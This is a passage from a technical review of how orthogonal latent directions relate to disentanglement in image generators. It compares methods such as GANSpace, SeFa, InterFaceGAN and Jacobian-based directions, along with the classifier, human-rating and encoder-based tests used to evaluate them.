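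$$\frac{\|J_s^{\top}J_c\|_F^2}{\|J_c\|_F^2\,\|J_s\|_F^2}$$

plus a small constant in the denominator. With one column in each group, this is the squared cosine, so shrinking the columns does not lower it as it lowers OroJaR. Dimensions within a group can overlap freely. The accompanying theorem accordingly promises only to recover each group as a whole, up to any invertible change within it.

Timilsina and colleagues estimate $J_s^{\top}J_c$ by backpropagating from random vectors in image space and averaging the products of the resulting content and style gradients. They avoid finite differences because these would need several passes and a separate step size for each group. Their method needs a reasonable number of random vectors, because with only one, the estimated ratio is almost exactly 1 whatever the angles are, and with $K$ it stays near $1/K$ even for perfectly orthogonal groups.

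They trained a version of StyleGAN2 with and without the penalty, and measured style diversity as the average perceptual distance between images with the same content and different styles. The penalty raised this distance from 0.41 to 0.45 on animal faces and from 0.25 to 0.34 on human faces. In the displayed examples, changing the pose in the model trained without the penalty could turn a tiger into a leopard, while the full model kept the same animal. This comparison isolates the penalty's effect better than OroJaR's experiments do, but greater diversity does not by itself mean better separation. The evidence that the animal stays the same as the pose changes is again a judgement by eye.

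## Orthogonal directions in image generators that are already trained

Adding a penalty requires retraining the generator, which few people have the compute to do for a large model. Many researchers instead leave the generator unchanged and search its latent space for useful directions. An edit replaces the latent vector $z$ with $z+\alpha n$, where $n$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Most of these searches return perpendicular directions, but often only because the method requires them to be perpendicular.

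### PCA and the first layer's weights

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) looks for the directions along which a generator's internal values vary most. StyleGAN has two latent spaces, $\mathcal Z$ and $\mathcal W$. Its eight-layer mapping network turns a random input $z$ in $\mathcal Z$ into an intermediate vector $w$ in $\mathcal W$, which controls every layer of the generator. GANSpace samples many values of $w$ and applies PCA to them, so its directions are perpendicular in $\mathcal W$.

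In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first component mostly changed apparent gender, while the second changed both gender and head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first three layers rotated the head with little other change. In all the models that Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes of viewpoint and layout were limited to about the first 20 components.

BigGAN has no $\mathcal W$ space, so GANSpace applies PCA to the output of its first linear layer and uses regression to find a latent direction $u_k$ for each component:

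$$u_k=\arg\min_u\sum_j\|u\,x_{jk}-z_j\|^2$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the coordinate of sample $j$ on component $k$. For a linear layer, the $u_k$ are perpendicular, although the regression does not require it. If the layer's weight matrix has singular values $s_k$ and right singular vectors $v_k$, and the latent dimensions are independent with equal variance, then $x_k=s_k\,(v_k\cdot z)$ and the regression gives $u_k=v_k/s_k$. Right singular vectors are perpendicular, so any departure from 90 degrees between the $u_k$ comes from sampling error.

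Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, get directions from the weights without any samples. Their method, SeFa, looks for unit vectors $n$ that make $\|An\|^2$ as large as possible, where $A$ is the weight matrix of the first layer. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the unit length leads to

$$A^{\top}A\,n=\lambda n$$

so every solution is an eigenvector of $A^{\top}A$. Maximising alone would return the same vector every time, so Shen and Zhou take the eigenvectors with the $k$ largest eigenvalues. These are perpendicular because $A^{\top}A$ is symmetric. For StyleGAN, $A$ stacks the matrices that convert $w$ into settings for the chosen layers. The calculation takes less than a second.

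SeFa's directions also have perpendicular effects on the output of the first layer. Wei and colleagues therefore treat SeFa as a special case of OroJaR that makes this layer exactly orthogonal and leaves the others unchanged. The later layers can still make the effects overlap. Suppose the first layer doubles $z_1$ and keeps $z_2$, and the next layer uses the first result to control the brightness of a three-pixel image and the second to control a lamp in the first pixel. SeFa returns the two latent axes, but their effects on the image, (2, 2, 2) and (1, 0, 0), are 55 degrees apart.

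### Distinguishable directions and the image metric

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020) trains the directions instead. The method generates an image, shifts the latent vector along one of $K$ directions and generates a second image. A separate network, the reconstructor, receives both images and predicts the direction and size of the shift. The method trains the directions and the reconstructor together, which favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart.

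When Voynov and Babenko left the directions' lengths free, some grew so long that a shift turned nearly every image into the same one. They therefore tried directions of length 1, with and without a requirement that they be perpendicular. Both versions produced similar sets of directions. The perpendicular version gave more varied or more interesting directions for anime faces and BigGAN, but had no practical benefit for handwritten digits or CelebA.

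*The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) measures how different two images look with LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations of a trained vision network and approximates human judgements of similarity. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from the latent vector to those activations. The matrix $H=J^{\top}J$ is the image metric pulled back to latent space, and for a small step $v$, $v^{\top}Hv$ approximates the squared change in the image. The eigenvectors of $H$ are the right singular vectors of $J$, so they are perpendicular in latent space and have perpendicular effects on the vision network's activations, though their effects on pixel values can still overlap.

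$H$ also changes from one latent vector to another. Wang and Ponce tested how well the eigenvectors of $H$ at one latent vector predicted the rates of image change at another. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation averaged 0.93 in BigGAN, 0.87 to 0.89 in the $\mathcal W$ spaces of StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, and 0.64 to 0.73 in their $\mathcal Z$ spaces. They averaged $H$ over many latent vectors to get one set of directions for the whole space, so the directions' effects may overlap somewhat at any particular latent vector.

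| Method | Perpendicular in latent space? | Perpendicular effects? |
|---|---|---|
| GANSpace on StyleGAN | yes, in $\mathcal W$ | not required |
| GANSpace on BigGAN | not required, but nearly so | on the first linear layer's output |
| SeFa | yes | on the first layer's output |
| Voynov and Babenko | optional | not required |
| Wang and Ponce | yes | on LPIPS activations, at one latent vector |

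This orthogonality is not evidence that the generator is disentangled, because the right singular vectors of an untrained network's Jacobian are also orthogonal. Evidence of disentanglement has to come from a test that orthogonal directions could fail.

Wang and Ponce found that the eigenvalues of $H$ span five to ten orders of magnitude, so most latent directions barely change the image. This is another reason to distrust latent angles. Suppose $u$ turns a head and $n$ is a perpendicular direction of the same length with no visible effect. Then $u+n$ and $u-n$ are perpendicular to each other, but both turn the head in the same way.

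Wang and Ponce's measurements also help explain why SeFa works even though it ignores most of the network. In a trained BigGAN, the later layers strongly amplify the same directions as the first few layers. When they shuffled the weights, this agreement disappeared.

### Checking edits with attribute classifiers

The most direct test is to edit many images and measure what else changes. Shen and Zhou trained a classifier on CelebA's labels, moved 2,000 generated faces along each direction, and recorded how much each attribute score changed. They compared SeFa with *InterFaceGAN*, a supervised method from Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020). It labels generated faces with a classifier, fits a plane in latent space that separates, for example, faces with glasses from faces without, and edits faces by moving their latent codes perpendicular to that plane. Both methods used a ProGAN trained on CelebA-HQ,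 a high-resolution version of CelebA.

| Intended edit | Method | Change in gender | Change in age | Change in glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | InterFaceGAN | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gender | SeFa | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Age | InterFaceGAN | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Age | SeFa | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Glasses | InterFaceGAN | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Glasses | SeFa | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

SeFa's directions are exactly perpendicular, but its best direction for glasses changes gender and age far more than glasses. In Shen and Zhou's table, the rows for gender and glasses are identical because SeFa found no separate direction for glasses, though their text says that age and glasses share a direction. They point out that glasses change the image too little for a method that looks for large changes. Pose was much easier to separate. Both methods' pose directions changed the pose score by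 more than 0.5 and the scores for gender, age and glasses by at most 0.11.

SeFa did somewhat better than GANSpace on the same kind of test (0.38 against 0.33) with a StyleGAN trained on faces. In 59% of comparisons, users judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute better. Both methods return perpendicular directions, so orthogonality can't explain the difference.

The classifier can also be wrong. If older people in its training photographs wear glasses more often than younger people, the classifier may give a higher age score when an edit adds only glasses. The test also misses any change that has no label, such as a different background.

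### StyleGAN's latent spaces

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, proposed two tests that need neither an encoder nor known factors. One of them, perceptual path length, measures how smoothly the image changes along a path between two random latent vectors. It takes two points on the path a step of $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ apart, computes the perceptual distance between their images, divides by $\epsilon^2$ and averages over 100,000 samples. A lower value means that the image changes more smoothly. Karras and colleagues later used this test to judge StyleGAN2.

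Linear separability measures how well a flat boundary in latent space predicts each of CelebA's 40 attributes. Classifiers label 200,000 generated images, and the procedure keeps the half with the most confident labels. It then fits a linear classifier to the latent vectors and computes the conditional entropy $H(Y_i|X_i)$, the uncertainty about the label $Y_i$ that remains once the side of the boundary, $X_i$, is known. The score is

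$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40}H(Y_i|X_i)\Big)$$

and a perfect score is 1. The results for generators trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, were:

| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no mapping network | $\mathcal Z$ | 412 | 10.8 |
| Conventional, eight-layer mapping network | $\mathcal Z$ | 896 | 170.3 |
| Conventional, eight-layer mapping network | $\mathcal W$ | 325 | 6.5 |
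| StyleGAN, no mapping network | $\mathcal Z$ | 284 | 9.9 |
| StyleGAN, eight-layer mapping network | $\mathcal W$ | 234 | 3.8 |

The two rows for the conventional generator with a mapping network give the cleanest comparison, because they describe two latent spaces of the same model. $\mathcal W$ is much better on both tests, although the exponential in the separability score exaggerates the difference. Scores of 170.3 and 6.5 correspond to average entropies of 0.13 and 0.05 nats per attribute.

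The proposed explanation is that $\mathcal Z$ has a fixed distribution. Suppose the training photographs include men and women with short hair but only women with long hair. The generator has to avoid producing long-haired men, but the Gaussian prior leaves no gap for them, so the mapping from $\mathcal Z$ to gender and hair length has to be curved. The distribution of $w$ is not fixed in advance, so the mapping network can leave a gap there and let each factor vary along a straighter line.

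Path length and separability can both give good scores to an entangled space. As *OOGAN* (2019) points out, path length cannot show whether a smooth change involves one factor or several, and a dimension that changes nothing gets the best possible score. Separability can miss entanglement when attributes occur together. If every older face wore glasses and no younger one did, one plane would predict both attributes perfectly, even though there might be no direction that adds glasses without ageing the face. Rotating or skewing the latent space also leaves separability unchanged, because a linear classifier can undo both.

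StyleGAN's third latent space, the style space $\mathcal S$, comes after $\mathcal W$. Each layer converts $w$ into a list of numbers, and each number adjusts one channel of that layer. Together, these numbers make up $\mathcal S$. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) found that in StyleGAN2, $\mathcal S$ is significantly more disentangled than the other intermediate latent spaces it examined, including $\mathcal W$.

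This makes sense given the architecture. The layers that read $w$ begin with a matrix multiplication, so they can undo any rotation of $\mathcal W$, and its axes have no special role. Each style number acts on a single channel, so rotating $\mathcal S$ would generally change how the generator works. Since scores such as DCI and MIG penalise rotated codes, $\mathcal S$ may score better partly because its axes are more meaningful, rather than because it separates factors that $\mathcal W$ cannot.

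### Why age and glasses stay mixed

Shen and colleagues labelled 500,000 generated faces and then measured the angles between InterFaceGAN's attribute directions. In the $\mathcal Z$ space of ProGAN, the directions for gender, age and glasses were far from perpendicular, and the three attributes were correlated similarly in the generated faces and the training photographs. In StyleGAN's $\mathcal W$ space, almost all the directions were perpendicular, but making a face much older still tended to add glasses.

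The overlap in $\mathcal Z$ follows from its Gaussian distribution. Suppose each attribute's score rises linearly along its own unit direction. The correlation between two scores then equals the cosine between their directions. If age and glasses have a correlation of 0.5, their directions have to be 60 degrees apart, and moving one unit along the glasses direction $n_g$ also moves the face half a unit along the age direction $n_a$. Shen and colleagues correct this by subtracting the overlap:

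$$n=n_g-(n_g\cdot n_a)\,n_a$$

Moving along $n$ leaves age unchanged and still adds 0.75 units of glasses. In the examples, this correction added glasses to a face without ageing it. The method needs labels to identify which directions to separate. Perpendicular directions chosen without labels could each change both age and glasses.

The correction does little in $\mathcal W$, where the directions are already nearly perpendicular. Shen and colleagues suggest that the distribution of $w$ is more complicated than a Gaussian and that flat boundaries may not describe the attributes accurately. This fits the observation that small edits worked about equally well in both spaces and that attributes mixed mainly in large edits. Perpendicular boundaries guarantee that an edit changes only the intended attribute if the scores keep rising linearly, but a large edit can leave the region where they are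 roughly linear.

PCA can mix correlated attributes even if the generator encodes them on separate axes. Suppose age and glasses lie on perpendicular axes of $\mathcal W$, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. The first principal component then combines them equally, as "older with glasses", and has variance 1.5. The second, "older without glasses", has variance 0.5. The two components are perpendicular, but moving along either one changes both attributes. When the variances are equal, even a tiny correlation rotates the components 45 degrees from the attribute axes. If age had a standard deviation of 2 instead, the rotation would be about 17 degrees.

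Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled and that replacing PCA with ICA improved the edits. ICA does not force the directions to be perpendicular, but it does assume independence, so it does not fully solve the age and glasses problem, where the attributes are correlated in the photographs.

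In other cases, the generator may have no direction that separates two attributes. Its training rewards realistic images, and the discriminator can classify an unusual combination as unrealistic. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier also moved it to an open road, and that turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. An edit that added wrinkles to adult faces had almost no effect on a child's. Rotating the latent space can't fix this because it doesn't change which images the generator can produce.

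### What people see

Human ratings avoid the classifier's errors and are not limited to a list of attributes. Voynov and Babenko asked eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision whether each direction had a consistent effect on ten images and changed a single, easily interpreted factor. They compared the trained directions with the latent axes and with random perpendicular directions, and measured how accurately a reconstructor distinguished the directions in each set.

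| Directions | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | CelebA-HQ | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated interpretable: random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Rated interpretable: latent axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Rated interpretable: trained | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Told apart: random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Told apart: latent axes | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Told apart: trained | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

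These results are strong evidence that making latent directions perpendicular doesn't guarantee that people can interpret them. The random directions and the latent axes are all exactly perpendicular, but people could interpret almost none of them on digits and anime faces. Making directions easy to tell apart doesn't guarantee it either. On CelebA-HQ, the reconstructor was much more accurate with the trained directions than with random ones, yet people rated the two sets almost the same.

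BigGAN was an exception because its latent axes did nearly as well as the trained directions. This is probably because this version of BigGAN sends different groups of latent dimensions to different layers, so changing one dimension affects only part of the image generation process. Most of the interpretable axes changed colour or texture, while most of the interpretable random directions zoomed in or out.

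Wang and Ponce ran a larger study with 185 online participants and four GANs. They compared the metric's ten strongest eigenvectors with its ten weakest and with random directions perpendicular to the fifteen strongest. Participants saw a change in 93.5% of cases for the strongest eigenvectors, 89.8% for the random directions and 48.5% for the weakest eigenvectors. The strongest eigenvectors also had slightly more consistent effects across images than the random directions (6.7 against 6.4 on a nine-point scale).

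Participants, however, found the changes no easier to describe, rating the difficulty at 4.9 for the strongest eigenvectors and 4.8 for the random directions, a difference well within chance. The metric is therefore useful for finding directions that change the image a lot without searching hundreds of dimensions, but this study gives little reason to think that those directions match factors people would name.

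### Fitting an encoder afterwards

Scores such as MIG need an encoder, which an ordinary GAN lacks. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, add one after training. They first train an ordinary StyleGAN2 and find ten perpendicular directions of length 1 in $\mathcal W$, which form the columns of a matrix $N$. The coordinates of $w$ along these directions, $wN$, become the new ten-dimensional code. They then generate 500,000 images and train an encoder $E$ to recover the code from each image by minimising

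$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E(G(w))-wN\|^2$$

The encoder never sees the factor labels, and once trained it can be applied to real images as well as generated ones.

They compared GANSpace, SeFa, a perpendicular version of Voynov and Babenko's method, and a new method called DeepSpectral. DeepSpectral computes the Jacobian of the map from $w$ to a deeper layer or to the image, at one fixed latent vector, and takes the right singular vectors with the largest singular values. The table shows the average MIG. Cars3D (rendered cars) and 3D Shapes (simple rooms) were described earlier. MPI3D contains images of a robot arm, and Isaac3D has nine factors.

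| Method | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| SeFa | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four methods use perpendicular latent directions, yet on 3D Shapes and Isaac3D the best scores are two to three times the worst, so the choice among perpendicular directions matters. DeepSpectral's result on 3D Shapes suggests that looking beyond the first layer can help, but the method did no better than SeFa on the other datasets.

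Khrulkov and colleagues found that these scores matched or beat those of most VAEs in Locatello and colleagues' large study, usually with less variation between seeds. On Cars3D, GANSpace's average was higher than any VAE method's. The comparison is a little rough because they had to read the VAE scores off published plots for every dataset except Cars3D. The VAE study also varied the regularisation strength, which probably accounts for some of its larger spread, and the StyleGAN2 generator is a very different network from the VAEs' decoders.

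SeFa also scores well on Isaac3D, with 0.45 compared with 0.33 and 0.40 for two versions of InfoStyleGAN, which trains StyleGAN with a term that encourages disentanglement. But SeFa's result comes from a single generator, and only the encoder's training was repeated, so the standard deviation of 0.005 doesn't include variation between generators.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary GAN training can separate factors about as well as VAE training does, if someone picks the right directions after training. It doesn't show that the factors have perpendicular effects on the image. A low score could also come from the encoder, which learns only from generated images and may do worse on real ones.

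### Diffusion models

The same geometry applies to any differentiable generator. A diffusion model that adds no fresh randomness as it removes noise is a function from a noise image to a finished picture, so it has a Jacobian with singular vectors. Wang and Ponce's method finds the strongest directions using only products of the metric with vectors, which avoids building the full matrix. But each product would still involve every denoising step, and the latent vector is as large as the image the model denoises.

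Hahm and colleagues' training penalty avoids this problem by using the Jacobian at a single denoising step. Directions found this way depend on both the step and the image, so a direction that turns one face may not turn another. Their effects are perpendicular by construction, like those of the metric's eigenvectors in a GAN, so they need the same checks with classifiers, people or known factors.

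Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the geometry of trained generators easier to measure. In 2025, Galperin and Köthe computed manifold entropies and Hadamard gaps for BigGAN. These measures score a generator's existing axes instead of replacing them with singular vectors, so a poorly aligned generator can score poorly. Developers do not usually use such measures to evaluate image generators. Huang and colleagues judged their 2025 GAN mainly by the quality and variety of its images, and developers of text-to-image models also test how well a picture matches its prompt. These tests would give the same results after any rotation of a generator's latent space, provided its prior has no preferred directions.
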